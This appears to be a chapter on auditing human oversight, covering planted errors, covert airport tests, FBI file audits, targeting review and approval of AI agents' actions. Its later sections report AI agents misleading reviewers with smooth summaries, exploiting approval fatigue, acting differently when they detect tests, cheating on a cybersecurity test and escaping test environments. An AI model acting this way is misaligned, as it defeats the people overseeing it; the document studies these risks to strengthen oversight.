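Suppose software helped to select 600 of 1,000 targets, and 12 of those 600 strikes hit the wrong building, compared with 4 of the other 400. The error rates would be 2 per cent with AI and 1 per cent without it. If the records mention AI in only half of the cases where it helped, the 300 strikes recorded as using AI will still show an error rate of 2 per cent. But the remaining 700 will include 10 errors, or 1.4 per cent, so the difference will look much smaller than it is. If the records never mention AI, nobody can make the comparison.

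A box marked "AI used" would be a start, but it would soon lose its value because officers could truthfully tick it for nearly every strike once a system like Maven handles most targets. The record would need to state whether the software proposed the target, ranked it, summarised the intelligence or only formatted the report. This information also has to be carried over when one document is used to produce another. In the case of the Chinese ship, a note on the first chatbot answer would have been little use if it had disappeared when the analyst turned that answer into a standard report.

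## Planted errors, covert tests and blind re-review

Even a log that recorded exactly what the software contributed to each strike would not show whether the approving officer would have noticed a mistake. The most direct way to find out is to insert a *planted error*, a known mistake, among real cases and see what officers do. In a *covert test*, undercover staff try to get something past the whole system. In a *blind re-review*, a new reviewer judges an old case without seeing the original decision. Civilian agencies have used methods like these for years.

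### Fictitious guns in real luggage

Most airport screeners who check X-ray images of bags will never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that a screener who doesn't spot the fake within a set time gets a message saying so. Another message confirms a hit, and a third appears if the screener raises an alarm over a bag with no fake in it. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for people who watch radar screens or inspect factory goods.

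The method is supposed to both measure and improve screeners' performance. The expected improvement rests on the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In the threshold model used earlier, an officer who reads 1,000 files containing 10 errors catches about 1. If headquarters adds 90 planted errors that look just like real ones, the officer grows more suspicious and catches about 4 of the 10 real errors. But the officer also has to read 90 extra files and wrongly rejects about 16 sound ones, up from less than 1. Airports can't easily confirm that the method helps screeners find real bombs, because so few arrive.

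This improvement disappears if the officer can tell which errors are fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate a representative sample of projected images. The screeners noticed artefacts in 24 per cent and unrealistic scenarios in 26 per cent. At least half of the images therefore had neither problem, but screeners could learn to recognise fakes from the rest. The feedback messages probably speed up this learning, since they reveal which images were fake.

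Recognisable fakes also inflate the score. Suppose a screener recognises a quarter of the fakes by their image artefacts and catches 40 per cent of the others by searching the bag. The airport will record a detection rate of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 55 per cent, although the screener would catch only 40 per cent of real weapons. This inflation matters because many countries require threat image projection, and airports use it to identify weak screeners.

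Some projection results never reached the people who could have compared them. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that airports send complete results to the national database of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States. GAO reports that the TSA has since carried out the recommendation.

### What ten planted errors can show

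Planted errors have a great advantage over real ones because somebody already knows the right answer. If 2 per cent of nominations are wrong, a reviewer has to make about 500 decisions to encounter ten real errors, and headquarters may never learn which ten they were. But headquarters can plant ten errors in a week and count how many the reviewer catches.

Ten are enough to separate very good reviewers from very bad ones. If a reviewer catches each planted error with probability h, independently of the others, the chance of catching exactly k out of ten is

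C(10, k) · h^k · (1 − h)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors from ten. Suppose headquarters sets the pass mark at seven. Adding up the terms from seven to ten gives the chance of passing.

| True catch rate | Chance of catching seven or more |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98.7% |
| 70% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 17.2% |
| 30% | 1.1% |

In a test with ten planted errors and a pass mark of seven, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors fails only about 1.3 per cent of the time, and one who catches 30 per cent passes about 1.1 per cent of the time. But a reviewer who misses three errors in ten will usually pass. If an army tests 200 excellent reviewers, two or three will on average fail by chance, so a single failure is a better reason to retest someone than to end their career.

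Planting ten errors per officer gives a more precise estimate of a unit's catch rate than of any one officer's. If 20 officers receive ten each and together catch 120 of the 200, their average catch rate is probably between 53 and 67 per cent, assuming the officers are roughly alike.

Headquarters could use a unit's average catch rate on planted errors to estimate how many real errors it missed, which an override rate alone can't show. Suppose the unit catches 60 per cent of planted errors, and investigators confirm that 30 of its rejections that month were real errors. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 30 / 0.6 = 50 of them, and 20 led to strikes. That assumption is the estimate's weak point, because real errors may be harder to catch. If reviewers catch only 40 per cent of them, there were about 75, and 45 led to strikes.

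A fair test must also score how reviewers handle files without errors, since an officer who rejects everything will catch all ten planted errors. Adding ten files with planted errors to 500 files, ten of which have real errors, raises the error rate from 2 to 3.9 per cent, which may make reviewers slightly more alert than they would be without the test. Headquarters could keep some planted errors in the queue permanently, so that it measures reviewers under their normal working conditions.

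### Undercover at the checkpoint

Threat image projection tests only how a screener responds to images on a screen. In a covert test, a person carries a fake weapon through the checkpoint, which can show whether the metal detector works and whether an officer will search a suspicious passenger properly.

In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got past TSA staff in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, a tester set off the alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. The department's inspector general, John Roth, told Congress in *TSA* (Roth, 2015) that his staff had run multiple tests at eight airports, with consistent results at every one, though the details are classified.

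The department had suggested that the testers were highly trained specialists, but Roth said they were ordinary auditors without special knowledge (The Washington Times, 2015), which makes the result worse. Chance does not plausibly explain it either, because if the 70 tests were a fair sample, the true failure rate was very likely between 88 and 99 per cent.

The testers hid their weapons on purpose, while many travellers with a gun have forgotten it in a bag, so the result doesn't mean that 19 out of 20 guns get onto aircraft. Roth also found failures of technology and procedure as well as human error, so the misses can't all be put down to inattentive screeners. A covert test is a good way to find out whether the system would stop an attack, but someone still has to work out why it did not. In an earlier test of checked baggage, Roth's office found that the TSA had no process for identifying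 the cause when equipment failed.

Results had improved at most modestly by 2017. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who said a failure rate of 80 per cent was "in the ballpark". CBS News reported more than 70 per cent, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *TSA agents routinely fail to spot threats, federal investigation finds*. Both figures come from leaks about a classified report, and outsiders can't tell how much of the change was real without knowing the number of tests or the items used.

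The TSA also runs covert tests on itself, but it could not ensure the quality of results from tests run by airport staff, according to GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019). The report compared detection rates when airport staff and headquarters staff ran the same tests, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from early 2018. The public version omits the rates. Local testing has some obvious problems, since screeners may recognize the testers and a manager who runs the test may also want the airport to do well. HSToday reported that the TSA had earlier hired a contractor to run independent tests as a check on its own.

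A good test does little if nobody acts on the results. The TSA's headquarters inspectors submitted nine vulnerabilities to a process meant to fix them, and by September 2018 it had formally resolved none. In some cases the TSA took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. Roering (2015), a TSA manager, told the Senate that waiting times came first on the daily dashboard and that long queues required immediate reports. The local covert tests, by contrast, did not count towards any performance metric, so in the terms of the multitask model, the TSA was rewarding speed. Screeners who failed a local test had some remedial training and went back to work.

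### Missing papers and wrong facts

The FBI's surveillance applications are closer to target files, because a reviewer approves a written case against a person who can't answer it. To monitor someone in the United States as a suspected foreign agent, the FBI applies to a secret court, which normally hears only the government. Since 2001, the FBI agent making the case has had to keep a *Woods file* containing a document to support every factual claim in the application. The FBI agent and a supervisor sign a form confirming that they checked each claim against the file.

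In early 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general checked some of these signatures. His staff selected 29 applications from eight field offices and asked for the files (Horowitz, 2020, *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*). The FBI could not find four of the files and did not know whether three of those had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained claims that the documents contradicted or did not clearly support. They averaged about 20 such problems each, and the worst had about 65.

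Horowitz had only compared applications with their files, so his findings did not show that the surveillance requests were false. He had not checked whether proof existed elsewhere or whether any error mattered. The Justice Department checked both, and that summer its *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers* announced that it had found only two material errors, neither of which invalidated the court's permission. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) lists four, perhaps because the department reported further errors to the court in October 2020.

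| Fault in the 29 applications | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Proof missing from the file but found elsewhere | A claim whose source document was in another FBI file | 209 |
| Error that the department judged immaterial | A trip to the country under suspicion that was really to another continent | 205 |
| Error that the department judged material | Praise for an organisation, without the context that the speaker wanted to provoke the police | 4 |

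In half of the 418 faults, therefore, the claim had support but the agent had failed to file it. An auditor who counted only missing documents would have exaggerated the danger to the people under surveillance. Supervisors had still signed for files that lacked the documents listed on the form, and an auditor who counted only material errors would have missed this.

The four material errors were under 2 per cent of the 209 errors that the department reported to the court, but they occurred in three of the 29 applications, or about 10 per cent, which is less reassuring. Three of the four arguably made the target look more suspicious than the evidence did. The department also judged for itself which errors were material. A mistake about which continent someone had visited may have made no difference to the court, but an outsider's judgement would have been more convincing.

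The same distinction applies to a strike. If the file lacks a copy of a photograph, but the photograph exists and shows a warehouse, the fault is one of form. A complete file can still name the wrong target if a family has moved into the building and nobody checked. Horowitz's method would have missed this second kind of error, since his staff did not look for relevant facts that an application had left out.

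The FBI and the department already ran accuracy reviews, but they told field offices in advance which application they would examine. The offices could then gather documents that should already have been in the file. The blog emptywheel (2020) argued that such a review tests paperwork, and that reviewers should collect the files without notice before visiting the office. The announced reviews found about 390 issues in 42 applications, or about 9 per application, while the inspector general found an average of 20 per application. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but one would expect announced reviews to find fewer issues.

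FBI headquarters made little use of the 390 issues. Its lawyers tracked the field offices' reports only to confirm that each office had done its annual review, so the check on nominal compliance had itself become a formality.

### The second nurse

Hospitals have a second nurse check certain drugs to catch errors before they do harm. In an *independent* double-check, each nurse works out the dose alone, and then they compare answers. Often the first nurse instead says "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" and the second agrees. Researchers call this a *primed* check.

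Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital for a study published in 2021. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses they observed. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these doses (1 per cent) and a primed check for more than 92 per cent. Errors were about as common in these doses whether or not they were double-checked. This is good evidence that primed checks add little, but there were too few independent checks to show much about their effect. Where the check was optional, nurses who did it made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

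A 2018 randomised trial by Douglass and colleagues gives some reason to think a second person can help. They planted two mistakes in a simulated emergency. Only 9 per cent of nurses working alone noticed that the dose was wrong for the patient's weight. With a second checker, 33 per cent noticed, so two-thirds still missed it. For the other mistake, a wrong vial, the figures were 54 and 100 per cent. The trial was small, and the difference for the wrong dose could be chance.

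In a targeting cell, a second officer who sees that a respected colleague has approved the warehouse is primed to agree. The software should hide the first decision, the typed reasons and the names until the second officer has decided. It should probably also hide the machine's score in at least some cases, because otherwise both officers may defer to it. An army can run blind re-reviews on a random sample even when it doesn't have enough officers to review every file twice.

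### Testing officers without striking the plant

A fake gun projected onto an X-ray screen is harmless because it exists only on the screen, and the software reveals that it is fake as soon as the screener has decided. A planted target would have coordinates, so an aircraft might bomb that location if an officer approved the target and the safeguard failed.

Software could stop a planted file from leaving the approval screen, but people also pass on targets by radio, chat and screenshot, and a false report can spread far, as the one about the Chinese ship did. Giving planted targets coordinates in an empty desert would be safer, but officers would soon learn to identify the tests by their coordinates. Officers might also mistake a real nomination for a test and approve the strike, believing that nothing will happen.

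For these reasons, planted targets don't belong in a live strike queue. *Replayed cases* are a better option. Headquarters takes old nominations, some sound and some that turned out to be wrong, and restores each file to what the officer could see at the time. Officers then review the mixed files on a system with no connection to any weapon. The file on the school in Minab could be one of these cases, with its outdated entry and whatever images were available at the time. If most officers approve it, the problem is in the file or the procedure rather than one careless officer.

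Replays use errors that somebody has already discovered, which may be easier to spot than those still hidden. Officers also know that nobody will die, which could make them either less careful or more willing to refuse. An army can reduce this second problem by mixing replays into routine work on targets for which no strike is planned, so that officers don't know which files are tests. It must then keep a reliable list of every planted file and remove them all before a war starts, because any left behind would add another false entry to the database.

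That list would be safer with an inspector general or a separate command than with the reviewers' own commander, who has a reason to leak it if the results affect the commander's career. The launch officers at Malmstrom shared answers even without a leak from their commander. But if planted files sit in a working database, the people who release weapons need a way to recognise them too, and every extra person who can do so makes a leak more likely. This is another reason to keep tests on a separate system.

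The consequences of failing a test will affect how far later results can be trusted. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when overseers of AI agents miss a planted error, the employer should respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that Goodhart's law applies to it. Retraining seems right for a first failure, because a score on ten planted errors depends a lot on luck. But an officer who keeps failing should not approve strikes, and an army that never removed anyone would be running the tests for show. If a whole unit fails, headquarters should look at the workload and the software first.

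### How people would cheat

Each of these methods can be gamed. Reviewers can learn what planted errors look like, warn each other about them, or reject anything odd during the week of the test. Headquarters can respond by using each planted error only once and basing new ones on real mistakes. Someone who recognises a covert tester can tip off the people being tested, so testers should come from elsewhere. Offices that expect a re-review can tidy their files, so the re-reviewers should choose cases at random and collect them unannounced.

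Gaming these checks takes much more work than rubber-stamping, which takes one person a few seconds and leaves a normal record. To beat a well-made planted error, a reviewer has to open the file and look for signs of a fake, which is close to looking for mistakes. Sharing answers requires several people, any of whom may reveal it. If reviewers don't know which files the auditors will choose, the only safe way to make those files look good is to keep every file in order, and an honest review takes little more work than that.

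The threat of a test has to be credible, though. The FBI submitted 3,399 applications concerning people with US legal status over the five years the inspector general examined, and the audit sampled 29. Each application had less than a 1 in 100 chance of being sampled, which is too low to deter an agent tempted to skip the work.

Senior officials can cheat more easily than reviewers. They can order easy tests, decide that few errors are material, classify the results or leave the problems unresolved for years. A better answer key prevents none of this. The people who design the tests and judge the errors need to be independent of the officials whose record is at stake, and they need the right to report outside the department, for example to a legislative committee. The 2015 airport tests led to changes in the TSA's leadership, training and procedures after the inspector general took his findings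 to the head of the department and to Congress.

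## Auditing human oversight of capable AI systems

An officer's approval normally affects a single strike. A person who approves an AI agent's work may also help train its next version, because developers can treat approvals as evidence that the agent did well. Careless reviewers could then make the agent harder to oversee. A targeting cell faces this problem only if the army retrains its software on the cell's approvals.

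### When approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues describe how training could weaken human oversight. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. An alert reviewer might refuse a vague plan that a tired one accepts because the explanation reads well. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make later reviewers less attentive, and the cycle repeats. This is a case of Goodhart's law, and it doesn't require bad intent.

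A reviewer who is tired enough to approve everything teaches the agent nothing, because every plan earns the same reward. The harm comes from reviewers who still reject some plans, but for poor reasons. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 plans would do damage, and that the reviewer skims the summaries and rejects whatever sounds alarming. The results might look like this:

| Agent's summaries | Harmful plans approved | Harmless plans approved | Approval rate |
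|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 2 of 10 | 84 of 90 | 86% |
| Smooth | 8 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 98% |

Training on approvals pushes this agent towards smooth summaries. Reviewers then approve four times as many harmful plans, while the developer sees the approval rate improve. If the developer instead awarded one point for each harmless plan approved and deducted ten for each harmful one, candid summaries would score 64 and smooth ones 10. But the developer would first have to find out which plans were harmful, and can't learn that from the approvals. Mitchell and colleagues accept preference-based training as part of oversight only if somebody audits the approvals against independent measures of how well people are reviewing.

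### Evidence for parts of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and base their case for it on related findings. No published experiment appears to have followed the whole loop, from reviewer fatigue through training to worse reviews, but several studies have tested parts of it.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examines chatbots trained to satisfy their users and describes the two results closest to its own. Williams and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on user feedback learns to target susceptible users when it can identify them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* reproduced this targeting in its experiments. In theory, a model that can't tell its users apart will learn whatever suits the average user. Wen and colleagues (2025) showed that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead the people who evaluate it.

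By analogy, an agent that could recognise tired reviewers might give vague plans only to them, while one that couldn't would give everyone somewhat vaguer plans. Selective vagueness would be harder to catch, because an auditor is likely to be alert and would see only the clearer plans.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that the developers of a chatbot in production use tried to predict when users would give a thumbs-up, but found the predictions unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so it favoured flattery too. The developers kept the predictions as one of several scores for ranking possible replies. Approving a command is different from liking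 a reply, but an agent that learned to stop asking questions would be harder to supervise. The case also shows that developers can interrupt the feedback loop between user approval and training if they look for it.

Two other works bear on the training step. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which biases in people's preferences carry over into a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models, as training progressed, increasingly favoured the preferences of whoever graded them over users' instructions. These results make the loop plausible for agents but give little idea of how strong it would be. Developers are also moving towards feedback from other AI systems, which would reduce the influence of tired approvers but leave fewer people able to correct the model.

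### More reviews, less safety

An agent can wear out its reviewer even if nobody uses the approvals for training. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first. After a fixed number of reviews, reliability falls by two percentage points with each one after that, down to a floor of 20 per cent. When the decline started after 25 reviews, the reviewer reached that floor at the 65th, and sending all 125 test actions for review let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. When an automatic filter sent only 64 per cent of the actions to the reviewer, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, even though the filter cleared some dangerous actions by mistake.

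An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. A cautious filter that refers 88 per cent of harmless actions would give the reviewer 44 of them to check first. The malicious action would then be the 45th review, 20 past the point where the decline starts. Reliability would have fallen to 100 − 2 × 20 = 60 per cent, so the malicious action would get through 40 per cent of the time. With a filter that refers only 26 per cent, the attacker would need about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer's reliability started to fall. An enemy could try to exhaust a targeting cell with decoys in the same way.

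These results follow from the assumed decline in reliability, and Turan says a study with real people is still needed. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity also named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to an American government consultation, and Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. The companies have a commercial interest in fewer approval prompts, since interruptions make an agent less useful, but the high approval rates for coding agents give their argument some support.

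*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can be present long before anything visibly fails. An organisation that waits for an accident may therefore discover the saturation too late.

### Signs that a reviewer has stopped reviewing

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for signs that reviewers are overloaded. One sign is that review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or that review time doesn't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Another is that overrides decline over time or as the work gets harder. Reviewers should also ask for more evidence when more is at stake, and one who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing. This last measure is newly proposed, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

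These signs mostly measure reviewers against their own earlier behaviour, which seems fairer than holding everyone to sixty seconds per action. But a reviewer's rejections can also fall for innocent reasons, such as an improvement in the agent. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a month, of which 80 are harmful, and a reviewer rejects 60 of those and nothing else. Six months later the reviewer rejects only 30. If the agent now proposes 40 harmful actions, the reviewer is as good as before and 10 get through. If it still proposes 80, the reviewer has become much worse and 50 get through. A colleague who re-examined 300 of the approved actions without seeing the first decisions would find about 3 harmful ones in the first case and about 15 in the second.

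Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measures can be gamed too. Reviewers who know that headquarters counts requests for evidence can open the details of every action without reading them. An auditor could test for this by planting a contradiction that appears only in the details and checking whether reviewers notice it.

Another of their proposals is to examine the agent instead of the person, by checking whether its output becomes more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer shows signs of fatigue. This would come close to a direct test of the feedback loop, and the reviewer would have little to gain by gaming it. However, work late in a session may differ from work at the start, which could also change the output. A developer could control for this by giving reviewers breaks at random times and comparing the agent's output just before and after them.

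The signs may also appear because, in most agent software, the user who wants the task finished also has to approve each step, and so has a reason to say yes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the two roles and removing productivity targets that reward high output. This is practical for a bank's payments, but hardly for someone who uses an agent to tidy their own files.

### Finding the weak point

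When a reviewer misses something, an organisation needs to know why, and Gaube and colleagues list conditions that help explain it. To monitor a system, people must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and a remedy that would still work. If a user lets an agent delete the only copy of a folder, the prompt may not have mentioned the folder, the name may have been buried in 300 lines of text, or the user may not have known that there was no backup. Training the user in what to look for would not help if the prompt left out the folder.

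Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. One person checks individual outputs as they appear, developers monitor the system's performance over many cases, and compliance officers enforce the rules. A gradual decline in performance, as with the AI that misled physicians about heart sounds, is easier to see across many cases than in any one of them.

Their framework includes a template in which an organisation records who oversees what, with what authority and by which procedure. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling it in showed that two people formally shared oversight, so each could leave the work to the other. The template is useful, but a completed one is only a description, much like the Nimrod's safety case. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to test whether oversight meets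 legal requirements, partly because the criteria are hard to turn into tests.

### What the new rules check

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, though the Act exempts military ones. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stay alert to automation bias. Like the Senate's draft on military AI, Article 14 mostly requires abilities that overseers might not use. For many high-risk systems, the maker also assesses compliance, so it chooses and pays the checker. The duties have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

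Some US states are turning to outside auditors, with annual independent audits in Illinois's SB 315 and a registry of AI auditors in California. An annual audit can show that oversight works if the auditor may plant errors and re-examine approved cases, but an audit limited to reading policies and logs mostly shows that oversight exists. A registry can help a company find a qualified auditor, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the company still pays the auditor.

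In late September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. The report notes that funding, access and reporting lines remained unsettled. Under this wording, a company can comply by hiring an evaluator of its choice, and the evaluator does not have to test the people who approve agents' actions.

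### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had made a more demanding promise, which *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes in full. Outside evaluators would get ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. As background to these promises, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and that Anthropic's models had entered outside organisations' systems from supposedly sealed test environments.

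Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, had begun its work. Six METR employees receive access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for user data, legal material and details of model architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't prevent this, but it may ask METR to redact a few categories of information fixed in advance.

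Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it probably doesn't need Anthropic's money. Anthropic directly funds the evaluation work of Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it has a reason to keep a business partner happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter against combining these roles.

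Gyges objects that even METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, and METR's right to publish answers part of the objection, since a sudden end to its access would be hard to hide. But METR still can't compel Anthropic to fix anything, whereas the bank supervisors Amodei uses as a comparison can draw on the powers of the state.

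OpenAI's arrangement, set out in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

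Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces some of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This right is valuable because it lets readers see that the check was incomplete.

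Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluator groups seem able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

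In October, OpenAI also dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an evaluator where to look. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The approved list alone is strong evidence for that conclusion.

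Both programmes could reveal a lot about models and the software that monitors them, but as announced, none of OpenAI's four projects tests whether the people who approve agents' actions notice dangerous ones. Outsiders with legal powers may learn things that invited evaluators can't, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging about 80 incidents of "loss of control".

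### Evidence and independent checks

An auditor of human oversight will find the same few kinds of evidence in most organisations. Each kind is easier to produce than the oversight it is meant to demonstrate, but the auditor can check each with fairly little effort.

| Evidence offered | How it can be satisfied nominally | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| An approval for every important action | The reviewer clicks yes each time | Show harmless copies of dangerous actions and count the refusals |
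| Long review times | The reviewer leaves the window open | Compare times on simple and complex actions, then ask about a detail |
| A steady override rate | The reviewer rejects a few actions at random | Have a second person judge a sample of approved and rejected actions blind |
| Frequent requests for evidence | The reviewer opens the details without reading them | Plant a contradiction that only the details reveal |
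| The agent's report of its own work | The report leaves out failures | Compare the report with the raw log of actions |
| A completed oversight template | The organisation names overseers who lack time or authority | Run an unannounced drill in which they must stop the system |
| An outside evaluator's report | The company narrows the scope or withholds evidence | Let someone else choose the evaluator, and publish every refused request |

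Someone outside the team that built or uses the agent should run these checks, for the same reason a commander should not hold the list of planted targets. The last row is the hardest to put into practice because no public body yet appoints the evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### When the approver can't judge the work

Human oversight of AI agents should be much easier to audit than human oversight of targeting, because a developer can restore a copy of the computer as it was before an action, while an army can't restore a city. The developer can then show the same approval prompt to twenty reviewers and compare their answers. The developer can also plant a harmful command and replace it with a harmless one after the reviewer clicks, so that a missed error does no damage.

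Auditors can also test the agent itself. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file. An honest agent would report that the file is missing, while a deceptive one might invent a summary. Unlike target files, this kind of test is weakened if the agent recognises it, because the agent may then act honestly for that reason. Apollo Research notes that models' awareness of evaluation affects how they behave. Auditors therefore have to make tests resemble ordinary work closely enough to deceive both the agent and the reviewer.

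The greater difficulty is that the reviewer may not understand the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job. A rested, conscientious developer with full authority to stop an agent may lack the knowledge if the agent writes in an unfamiliar programming language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that approval prompts show commands instead of their effects on files, so even an expert may not see what a command will change.

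Faas and colleagues studied a simpler version of the task by asking psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which allows less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. They also had a sample solution to compare the answers with, which someone reviewing a new security system designed by an agent may not have.

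More time or rest won't help a reviewer who doesn't understand the work, and testing them with a planted error will only confirm the problem. An organisation can sometimes break the work into parts that specialists can check, or use automatic tests for properties that don't need judgment. Where neither is possible, it should not count the reviewer's approval as a safeguard. It would do better to limit what the agent can do on its own, for example by letting it change only a copy of the system until someone who understands the changes has examined them.
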